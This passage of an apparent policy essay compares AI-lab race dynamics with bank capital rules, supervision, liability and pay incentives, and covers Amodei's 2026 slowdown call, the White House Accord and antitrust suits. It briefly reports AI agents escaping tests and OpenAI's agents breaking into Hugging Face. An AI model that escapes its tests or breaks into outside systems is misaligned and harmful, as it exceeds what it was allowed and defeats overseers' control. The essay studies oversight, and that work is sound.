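When 20 cautious researchers move from B to A, the industry remains as cautious on average, but the total risk can rise. Suppose a developer has a 4% yearly chance of a catastrophic accident when 40% of its researchers are cautious, and that this chance halves with each 20-point increase in the cautious share. After the move, A's risk falls to 2.8% and B's rises to 6.7%. The chance of an accident at one or both rises from 7.8% to 9.4%, because B's risk rises by more than A's falls. If the 20 researchers leave the industry instead, the combined chance rises to 10.5%.

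The opposite is true if cautious people achieve little until there are enough of them to win arguments. Forty researchers out of 100 might lose every argument at both companies, while 60 out of 120 could make one company hold back. A's research staff also grows by a fifth while B's shrinks by a fifth, so the careful developer may take the lead and set an example for others. But a stronger A also puts more pressure on B to hurry, and some of the people who move will build more capable models, as Coxon did at Anthropic.

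The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which deprives it of its most effective critics. The departures from OpenAI in 2024 fit this pattern, but their effect on its safety is hard to see from outside. OpenAI later hired new safety staff, and by December 2025 it had the same safety grade as Anthropic. Both companies' agents escaped from tests the following summer, even though Anthropic had a larger concentration of cautious researchers.

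Staying isn't always the better way to be heard, however. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs and can still argue for caution inside Anthropic. But they wrote their warnings that September in reply to Coxon, and far fewer people would have read them if he hadn't resigned.

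## Bank rules and supervision as a check on competitive risk-taking

Employees who argue for caution inside an AI developer can expect to hear what Fannie Mae's managers heard before 2008, that a less careful rival will take the business. That argument is much weaker when a rule binds every competitor. Governments have imposed such rules on banks for decades and sent examiners to check compliance. Some changes in the rules and in how closely examiners looked affected certain banks more than others, so economists can study them almost as experiments.

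### How a common minimum works

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. A capital requirement sets a minimum ratio of capital to assets, usually after weighting each asset by how risky regulators consider it. Banking regulators agreed on the first international standard in Basel in 1988, and it set the minimum at 8%.

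The table compares two invented banks. Each has lent $100, earns 5% on its loans after expenses and pays 4% on the money it borrows.

| | Careful bank | Thinly funded bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | $100 | $100 |
| Deposits and other debt | $92 | $96 |
| Capital | $8 | $4 |
| Profit in a good year | $1.32 | $1.16 |
| Return on capital | 16.5% | 29% |
| Capital after losing $5 on loans | $3 | −$1 (the bank fails) |

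In good years the bank with less capital gives its shareholders a much better return. It could also lower its loan rates, take the careful bank's customers and still earn more on its capital. The careful bank's shareholders may accept this for a year or two, but eventually they are likely to ask why the bank needs so much capital.

If the law requires both banks to hold $8, both earn 16.5%. Shareholders may still dislike the lower return, but they can't get 29% by moving to the other bank. The requirement works even if neither bank believes its loans are dangerous. It also protects funders, because a fund that invests in the careful bank no longer falls behind one that invests in its rival. In Gan's race model, a common pace similarly makes AI developers willing to wait even when waiting reduces danger by much less.

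### Spain's reserves for bad years

Banks set aside part of their profits, called provisions, to cover loan losses. Ordinary provisions cover loans that have already gone wrong, so banks set aside least during a boom, when they are making many of the loans that will fail later. In 2000 Spain added a requirement called dynamic provisioning, which made banks build up a fund in good years and let them draw on it in bad ones.

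Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion and its losses average 0.4% a year over a full cycle of boom and recession. In a boom year it loses 0.1%, or €1 million, and must pay another €3 million into the fund. In a recession year it loses 0.9%, or €9 million, and the fund covers €5 million of that. In both years, the net charge against its profits is €4 million. The actual formula also took account of growth in lending and set upper and lower limits on the fund.

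In Rajan's model, bank managers hide losses until their rivals admit theirs. The Spanish formula made banks set aside provisions for losses before any manager had to admit a specific loss.

*Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) measured the effects. According to the 2012 working-paper version, the data covered almost all business lending in Spain, including more than 100,000 firms and 175 banks in any given year. The formula required more from some banks than from others because they held different kinds of loans. Many firms borrowed from several banks, so the researchers could compare how those banks lent to the same firm at the same time. Any difference was then unlikely to come from the firm itself.

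Spanish banks that had to set aside more after 2000 cut their lending to a given firm by more than other banks did. But the firms found credit elsewhere, and after three quarters their total borrowing had not visibly fallen. Their employment and chances of survival didn't change either. The rule did not prevent excessive lending, since Spain had an enormous credit boom until 2008, followed by its worst recession in more than 65 years.

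The reserves were much more useful in the crisis, because firms could no longer easily replace a bank that stopped lending. In the 2017 estimates, an extra percentage point of capital buffer raised the credit available to firms by 9 percentage points, their employment by 6 points and their likelihood of survival by 1 point. The estimates control for many characteristics of each bank, but banks with large reserves may also have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

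The Spanish results suggest that a rule for all AI developers could make an accident less damaging even if it hardly slowed development. The equivalent of a reserve might be spare computing power for safety tests or a tested way of shutting down a model, though a reserve helps only with losses that a company can survive.

### British rules and foreign branches

A common minimum also has to cover most of the competitors. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied a case in which it didn't. From 1998 to 2007, Britain's financial regulator set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it regulated. The ratios ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 10.8%. The 104 regulated banks included British banks and foreign banks' British subsidiaries, which are separate companies under British law. Another 173 foreign banks operated through branches regulated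 by their home countries, which typically required only 8%.

When the British regulator raised a bank's minimum capital requirement by one percentage point, the bank's lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. A bank with £1 billion in business loans would lend roughly £57 million to £80 million less than it otherwise would. The regulator based its decisions mostly on how a bank organized and reported its business, and Aiyar and colleagues found that changes in loan losses did not predict changes in the requirement. This makes it less likely that deteriorating loans led both the regulator to raise the requirement and the bank to cut its lending.

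Foreign branches responded by lending more, which offset about a third of the reduction in regulated banks' lending. Economists call this leakage. Aiyar and colleagues quote Paul Tucker of the Bank of England, who warned that a country's rules would have less effect if foreign lenders were free to "step into the gap".

In a companion paper, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) concluded that forcing foreign banks to turn their branches into regulated subsidiaries would not solve the problem, because some of the leakage came from competition between unrelated banks as well as from banking groups that moved loans from a subsidiary to a branch. They concluded that regulators in different countries would have to cooperate. Under the Basel rules that followed the crisis, when one country raises its capital requirement in a boom, other countries' regulators apply the increase to their own banks'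 lending there, up to an agreed limit.

Britain's average minimum requirement also fell, from 11.2% in 2003 to 10.2% in 2007, just before the crisis. A common rule can protect careful firms from their rivals, but the regulator can still lower the minimum too soon.

### What examiners add to a rule

A bank estimates the value of its own loans, so a bank that ignores bad loans can report plenty of capital. Supervisors send examiners to read loan files, question managers and rate the bank's condition. The law lets supervisors order a bank to raise more capital or stop a practice, and remove its executives. Three American studies suggest that supervisory attention reduces risk.

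*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021), studies the effects of a government office's 1983 move from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. The office supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that specialized in mortgages) in Texas and four nearby states. Only about a quarter of the supervisory staff made the move, which left fewer people to enforce the same capital rules. The number of examinations fell by about a third over the next two years.

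Savings and loans in the district then grew faster and took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed, at a high cost to the government. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, which would have ruined many Texas lenders anyway, so the risks the district's savings and loans took before then are better evidence than their failures.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied the opposite change, an increase in supervisors' attention. Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, work in twelve districts and spend extra hours on the largest banks in each. A bank near the top of one district can therefore get more attention than an equally large bank that ranks much lower in another. Compared with similar banks, the top-ranked ones had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and downturns hurt them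 less, yet they did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

That last result matters for the caution penalty because these banks became safer without visibly slower growth. Examiners may have prevented bad loans without stopping good ones. Investors may also have trusted banks more when they knew supervisors were watching closely, though the study can't separate these explanations.

Strictness matters as well as time. State and federal examiners inspect many state-chartered American banks in alternating years, on a schedule fixed in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), compared how the two treated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. Banks in states with more lenient examiners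 failed more often and were slower to repay the public money they received in the crisis.

The state examiners seem to have been lenient mainly because they worried about the local economy, and partly because they had fewer resources. The study did not find that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. Competition could also make a state lenient, because an American bank can switch from a state charter to a federal one, and many state agencies depend on fees from the banks they supervise. AI evaluators could face similar pressure if a developer can choose among them.

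### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent when he called for a slower pace on September 12, 2026. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that eight months earlier he had argued that slowing AI was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the danger from later ones.

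Amodei's first step was for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. According to ABC News, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step, and Amodei asked governments to require other developers to do the same. He considers it the key to the rest of his plan, because a company won't keep to a slower pace unless it can tell whether its rivals are doing so.

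The second step was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He listed possible agreements from the easiest to the hardest:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons
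- tests of models before release, perhaps run by a global standards body
- a speed limit on AI that can build better versions of itself
- a general slowdown, or even a pause

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter an attack. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count missile silos, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how fast AI improves itself.

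Rival developers mostly welcomed the proposal. Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He added that safety measures have significant costs and that a slower pace would be worth those costs. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed toward the right path. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set limits for everyone else.

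Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose shares had fallen after the call for a slowdown, told developers to "run as fast as you can". On September 14, President Trump phoned Huang while he was on stage at a conference, and Huang put the call on speakerphone. Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only benefit China, according to Slashdot.

### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

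Regulators imposed a capital requirement on banks, so the banks did not have to negotiate one with each other. Without a law, AI developers that want a common limit would have to agree on one themselves, and US antitrust law may forbid this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between rivals against the harm to competition, but they normally condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it.

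*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains that an agreement to pause could fall into that category. Even if a court considered the developers' reasons, it might not accept safety as a defense. An association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the danger is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, so developers' lawyers have good reason to advise against joining a pause.

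In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers pause work on similar models. They describe four versions of this scheme, and Felstead compares the legal risks.

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has made an agreement |
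| Developers agree to pause together under set conditions | High |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers pauses | Lower, but one developer's failed test still limits what the others produce |
| The law requires developers to pause | Mostly disappears |

The features that would make a voluntary agreement effective also make it legally dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace because each can see if the other cheats and would respond by speeding up. Developers would therefore want clear commitments, inspections and penalties, all of which a plaintiff could use to prove that an agreement exists.

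Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on September 18, six days after Amodei published his essay. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which could leave paying subscribers with worse ones. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the companies' fears are fake. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' support as acceptance.

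Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They also cite Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, and its policy chief's statement that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. These are only allegations, and working together on safety is not the same as agreeing to delay products. But other developers may avoid asking for permission if doing so can become evidence in a lawsuit.

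Governments could reduce the legal risk of cooperation between developers without exempting them from antitrust law altogether. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers how US policy could allow developers to test models together, share information and pool resources. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened a public inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he also considers it the least likely solution to arrive soon.

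Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue for a different structure for safety talks. A waiver would also be of limited use outside the United States. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that nobody in Europe could grant one.

### The White House Accord

Two weeks after Trump dismissed the concern as a hoax, his administration announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on September 29. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The commitments are voluntary. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead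 of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering making the accord binding.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they accepted. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

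According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They are therefore aimed at incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but could slow a developer, since monitoring uses computing power and an auditor may find problems that take time to fix.

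The accord sets only a weak common minimum. Every signatory has the same deadlines, so none gains an obvious advantage by going without a safety team or an auditor. But the published commitments call for internal standards without specifying how strict they must be. If one company required its auditor's approval before every major training run and another asked for only one report a year, both could say they had complied, but only the more careful company would bear the extra cost.

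### What AI lacks that bank supervision has

The main difference is that AI has no accepted measure of risk comparable to a capital ratio. Anyone who knows a bank's capital and weighted assets can calculate whether it meets an 8% minimum. AI developers choose their own capability thresholds and can redefine them, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI-accelerated research. They also run many of the tests themselves. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that regulation will be less powerful without "scientifically valid" ways to test models.

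Measures that are easy to check may miss the danger. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford suggested that governments could restrict developers' access to electricity, water and other resources for data centers. Electricity use is easy to measure, but a developer could use the same amount of power to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. A minimum share of computing power for safety work has a similar weakness, because a company could label routine product testing as safety work. In Gan's model, developers also responded to such a minimum by putting more of their remaining computing power into research.

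Banks also exploited weaknesses in how their risk was measured. Capital rules gave low risk weights to many highly rated mortgage securities, so banks needed little capital to hold them. UBS lost billions on securities that had seemed almost riskless. Agreeing on a measure therefore isn't enough to make a rule safe, and a bad measure can attract firms to the risks it misses.

Regulators can require particular precautions even when they can't measure the overall risk. If every developer had to monitor its training as OpenAI now does, for example, none could save computing power by skipping the monitoring. Inspectors could check whether it was running even if nobody knew exactly how much it reduced the risk. The rule would need regular updates, though, because a precaution that works on one model may fail on the next.

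Embedded evaluators would have access similar to a bank examiner's, but they would lack an examiner's legal powers. They could tell a developer that its safeguards are inadequate, and perhaps tell the public, but they couldn't order it to stop training. Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator, decides what METR may see and has redacted METR's published findings. Tabassi warned that outside auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until developers decide on and publish the measures they are committing to.

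The American studies don't show how well evaluators would do without legal powers. The banks that received more attention in Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser's study may have become safer because examiners gave good advice, or because managers knew that examiners could punish them. Advice would work just as well in AI. If the threat of punishment made the banks safer, embedded evaluators would need some other source of pressure, such as investors or insurers who act on their reports.

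The office move from Little Rock also shows that supervision depends heavily on having enough staff. Developers use valuable shares to recruit researchers who have many of the skills AI evaluators need. If an evaluator lost three-quarters of its staff to developers, its contracts would stay in force, but its inspections would become much less thorough. A government could prevent this by charging developers a fee and using the money to pay evaluators well, without letting each developer choose and pay its own evaluator.

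### Developers outside the rules

Chinese developers could weaken a US rule much as foreign branches weakened British capital requirements. Customers who want a more capable model than American companies are allowed to sell could turn to Z.AI or another foreign developer. The British figure of one-third is no guide to how many would switch. Software can cross a border in seconds, while lending depends partly on local knowledge of borrowers. But many companies and governments would hesitate to give a foreign AI access to their secrets.

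Leakage could also do more damage in AI than it did in lending. When a foreign branch made a loan that a British bank had refused, British banks did not bear the loss if the borrower failed. But a catastrophic accident at a foreign AI developer could harm people everywhere, including in the country that had restrained its own developers.

A rule that applies only to American developers can delay the global frontier by at most the length of their lead. Suppose foreign developers are 12 months behind and keep moving at their usual speed, while American developers slow to half of theirs. The foreign developers catch up after 24 months, when the most advanced AI in the world is 12 months behind where it would otherwise have been.

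This calculation assumes that foreign developers don't respond. If they learn mainly by copying American models, they would slow down too, and the delay would be longer. They might speed up if they attracted the customers and researchers that American developers lost. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. That is more plausible if the lead is long or foreign developers depend on American discoveries.

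Countries could copy part of bank regulators' solution. If a country applied its safety rules to every model sold there, foreign developers could not win its customers by ignoring them. The rules would have less effect on models that people can download and run themselves, and none on a foreign developer that trained a dangerous model without selling it. Regulating those cases would require the foreign government's cooperation, so Amodei's third step is harder to replace than his second.

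### Whether common rules protect large companies

Gomez argued that the rules for such an important technology should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Large developers can benefit from common rules because a slower pace may let them sell their existing models for longer, and the cost of compliance may keep new competitors out.

Suppose meeting a safety standard costs each developer $50 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than seven hours, on average. A start-up that had raised $500 million would spend a tenth of that on compliance every year. The rule would be far harder for the start-up to survive, even if it were no more dangerous than Anthropic.

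British capital requirements were also stricter for small banks. The smallest quarter of regulated banks had an average minimum of 12.3%, compared with 9.5% for the largest quarter. Banks that concentrated their lending in one industry also had higher minimums, as did those with few ordinary deposits, so the gap doesn't prove that the regulator was protecting large banks. It still shows that a rule can put smaller firms at a disadvantage even when there is a plausible safety reason for it.

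One reply is to exempt companies behind the frontier. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller AI companies from burdensome regulation. The Federal Reserve similarly spends most of its supervisors' time on large banks, and Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found that the extra attention made those banks safer without slowing their growth. A capability threshold would suit AI better than one based on revenue or staff, because a company such as Safe Superintelligence could develop a very advanced model before it had sales.

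However, exemptions can let activity escape a rule. Spanish firms whose banks cut their credit went to lenders that the rule affected less. If capable researchers could leave a regulated AI developer and build an equally dangerous model at an exempt start-up, the exemption would defeat the rule. The exemption works only if the rule starts to apply to the start-up before it builds such a model.

Having public officials write the rules would answer Gomez's complaint about who decides, but established companies could still influence the result. Aiyar and colleagues note that regulators chose the original Basel minimums partly so that banks could comply without raising much new capital. Such a minimum stops firms from becoming less careful but does little to make them safer. The signatories of the White House Accord have even more control, because each is to have its own internal standards in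 place by the end of January. If they write down only what they already do, they will have to change little, though the accord may still deter a rival from doing less.

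## Liability, pay and ownership as checks on risk-taking

Regulators can enforce a common limit only if they can measure what they are limiting, and AI has no accepted measure of danger. Rules about liability, pay and ownership avoid part of this problem because they change what the people in charge stand to gain or lose, and leave them to decide how careful to be.

### Bankers and shareholders who could lose more

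In New England after the Civil War, a banker's wedding date could affect how much he would lose if his bank failed. Traditionally a wife's movable property became her husband's, so his creditors could take it. New state laws let women who married after the laws passed keep their own property, out of reach of their husbands' creditors. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to study banks between 1867 and 1880.

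Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Managers who married later were probably younger, and inexperience could explain some of this. But the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which suggests that reduced liability was a cause.

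Until the 1930s, most American bank shareholders had double liability. If the bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 lost the share and could owe creditors up to another $100. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighboring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability had a 29% higher rate of distress, which included closures, takeovers and emergency share sales.

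The extra payment arrives only after a bank has failed, so double liability must have worked by changing how people behaved. In 1928 the limited-liability banks had no more debt and no less cash than the others, so an examiner looking at those figures would have missed the difference. The limited-liability banks may have made worse loans, or gambled after their first losses. Nervous depositors may also have withdrawn money from them sooner.

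Earlier studies of double liability reached different conclusions. Aldunate and colleagues cite a study by Richard Grossman in which states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during crises, and another by Kris Mitchener that found no clear relationship. One possible reason is that depositors watch a bank less closely if they expect its shareholders to repay them. Congress abandoned the system after 1933, partly because many shareholders who had no say in running their banks received large bills during the Depression. Double liability would raise the same objection at Anthropic, where public shareholders can't outvote the founders.

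### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, and further testing would remove that risk. The table shows how much the tests would be worth to the developer if it had to pay for any damage it caused, up to its full $500 billion value.

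| Damage from the accident | Worth of the tests to everyone | Worth of the tests to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $5 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $50 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

If the tests cost $20 billion in lost sales, they would prevent far more expected harm than that in the last two cases, but the developer would lose money by running them. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It also affects which companies get ahead, because liability gives a smaller developer much less reason to wait than its larger rival. A developer worth $5 billion would spend at most $100 million to remove the same 2% risk.

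Liability adds nothing if the accident would destroy the developer anyway. In the earlier growth models, a disaster that hit every company equally had no effect on selection, and a court could not change that by ordering a bankrupt company to pay.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making companies pay extra for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose one kind of carelessness causes a hundred $1 billion accidents for every $5 trillion catastrophe. Adding $50 billion to the damages for each smaller accident would charge developers for the full risk while they could still pay. American courts would probably resist, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm.

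The nuclear industry spreads the cost of large accidents across companies. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, each reactor's owner buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every owner must contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. Each company therefore stands to lose money if another is careless, which gives it a reason to press the others for better safety. A similar fund for AI would give a developer less to gain from a rival's failure, but it would also make careful developers pay for careless ones. The Act also caps the nuclear industry's total liability, so it doesn't solve the problem of very large accidents.

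### Lawsuits, insurance and the draft SAFE AI Act

Most lawsuits against AI developers so far concern harm that a large company can afford to pay for. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the company had cut safety testing from months to a week to launch the model before Google presented a rival. OpenAI denied responsibility. It introduced parental controls in September, though bad publicity may have influenced it as much as the legal risk. If juries make companies pay for shortened tests, rushing a launch becomes less profitable, but only where a victim can connect the injury to a particular model.

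A legal settlement can be large without threatening the company. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, 0.8% of its valuation at the time, to settle authors' claims that it had copied pirated books. Lawsuits also take years, and people who profited from a risky product may have left by then, as Character.AI's early investors had.

Insurers could make carelessness expensive before an accident by charging careless developers more. They would need to judge which developers were careless, so they would face the same measurement problem as regulators. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although another source thought the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is a tiny fraction of what a serious accident might cost. Several large insurers were meanwhile asking US regulators to let them exclude AI claims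 from ordinary business policies.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It seems to cover cases like an AI agent's break-in at an outside company, such as the one at Hugging Face. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the developer holds most of the evidence. A clause that removed this burden would make a break-in more expensive for every developer, including those whose rivals are careless. The limit in the table would still apply, because victims cannot collect more than a company has. Most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it passed.

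### How pay changes the way people judge risk

Liability falls on a company, but its employees decide how thoroughly to test a model. The best experiment on pay and risk comes from lending. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper asked experienced loan officers in India to judge real loan applications and randomly varied how they earned bonuses. The officers made 14,675 decisions. Some earned a bonus for each loan they approved, some a modest reward for loans that borrowers repaid, and some a larger reward for repaid loans with a penalty for defaults.

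The penalty made officers examine applications more thoroughly. It raised profit per loan by up to 3.5% of the median loan size compared with the modest reward, and only slightly reduced lending. Bonuses for approvals cut profit by up to 5% of the median loan size. They also led officers to give better ratings to loans of the same quality. A bank's directors could therefore have mistaken a worse set of loans for a safer one.

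AI developers should expect the same problem if the people who assess a model's dangers earn bonuses when it launches on time. Their assessments would falsely reassure the board and mislead outsiders who relied on the company's own ratings. Paying assessors the same whether or not a model launches would help, though any shares they held in the company would still give them an interest in its growth.

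In another part of the experiment, officers had to wait three months for their bonuses. Those working under the reward and penalty scheme put 5% to 14% less effort into screening, and their loans became somewhat worse. But waiting also reduced the harm from bonuses for approvals. Deferral seems to have weakened both good and bad incentives. The experiment didn't test the usual reason banks defer pay, which is to be able to cancel it if a loan or trade goes wrong later.

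After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tried to change bankers' pay directly. Since 2014, EU rules have limited senior bankers' bonuses to their fixed salary, or twice that if shareholders agree. The limit is the same whether a bonus rewards careful or reckless work. Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found that banks made up for the cap by raising salaries, and they found no reduction in risk-taking. Britain scrapped its cap in 2023.

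Clawbacks, which let a company reclaim pay, have somewhat better support. *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko and colleagues, 2023) found that US companies became less risky after adopting them, although companies that chose to adopt them may have been growing more careful anyway. In a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England, Qun Harris and colleagues found that bonus caps and the threat of losing a bonus both reduced risk-taking, but the effect weakened when people had to hit a demanding target to earn anything. Researchers racing a rival to release the best model face a similar target.

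AI developers give staff much of their pay in shares, and private companies let staff sell some of them from time to time. OpenAI's employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. Suppose a hasty release would raise the share price by 5% but create a 10% chance that the company later becomes worthless. An employee who keeps all her shares loses 5.5% on average (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945). If she can sell just over half of them at the higher price before the danger becomes known, she breaks even, and if she can sell more, she gains. Frequent sales therefore reward staff for releases whose benefits come early and whose harms come late.

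Selling shares can also make employees more willing to speak up. A researcher who has already sold $5 million of shares can better afford to support a delay or resign than one whose entire wealth depends on the next valuation.

A developer could require staff to hold their shares for ten years, or to forfeit them after a serious accident. If only one developer did this, its caution would make it harder to compete with Meta's cash offers when hiring. A rule for all developers would avoid that problem. But long holding periods don't ensure good judgment. Bank chief executives kept large stakes in their banks before 2008 and lost millions because they had not seen the danger.

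### What changed when banks sold shares to the public

Wall Street's investment banks were once partnerships. The partners' wealth stayed in the firm, often until they retired, and they were personally liable for its debts. Merrill Lynch listed its shares in 1971, Morgan Stanley in 1986 and Goldman Sachs in 1999. Michael Lewis, a writer and former bond salesman, has argued that no employee-owned bank would have borrowed as heavily or bought as many mortgage securities as the listed banks did before 2008. Three of the five largest independent US investment banks failed or sold themselves to larger banks that year, and the other two, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, became regulated bank holding companies.

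Five firms are too few to establish whether ownership was the cause. Alan Morrison and William Wilhelm argue that computers made trading a larger business that needed more capital than partners could supply. The banks might have taken more risk in that business under any owner. Partnerships also had a weakness. After Goldman lost heavily on bonds in 1994, dozens of partners retired to protect what they had left, which threatened the firm's capital when the firm most needed it.

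*The Stock Market and Bank Risk-Taking* (Antonio Falato and David Scharfstein, 2016) provides stronger evidence from ordinary banks. Banks took more risk after moving from private to public ownership than banks that had tried to do so and failed. Comparing these two groups helps account for the fact that a bank that wants to list may already be planning to expand. Falato and Scharfstein attribute the increase to pressure for short-term profits and a higher share price. Their result suggests that Anthropic, whose shares now trade every day, may face similar pressure, and it supports Altman's claim that OpenAI could do safety work more easily as a private company. However, no frontier developer could return to the old partnership model, because its staff could not finance the data centers.

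### Shareholders who own a bit of everything

Some shareholders have a financial reason to want caution even when it hurts one company. A pension fund that owns part of the whole stock market loses money when a company harms the wider economy. Madison Condon applied this argument to climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), and the same reasoning applies to AI.

In the earlier example, a delay left Anthropic worth 5% less, costing its shareholders $75 billion. Suppose the delay also lowers, by a tenth of a percentage point, the chance of a disaster that would halve the value of every company. If the world's shares are worth $150 trillion, this reduction is worth $75 billion to shareholders as a whole (0.1% × $75 trillion). A fund that owns the whole market therefore breaks even. For investors who own only Anthropic, the lower risk is worth $0.75 billion, a hundredth of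 what they lose from the delay.

José Azar and colleagues found that companies tended to cut carbon emissions after the largest index-fund managers engaged with them, which suggests that diversified owners can have some influence. Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found higher fares on US airline routes where the same investors owned competing airlines, though other economists dispute this result. If it is right, common owners can reduce competition, which might slow a race between AI developers but also harm their customers.

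The managers of diversified funds gain little from protecting the market. If a manager held 5% of the world's shares for a yearly fee of 0.05%, the delay would save its clients $3.75 billion on average but raise its fee income by less than $2 million a year. The manager could easily lose more than that by offending a company whose pension business it wants.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

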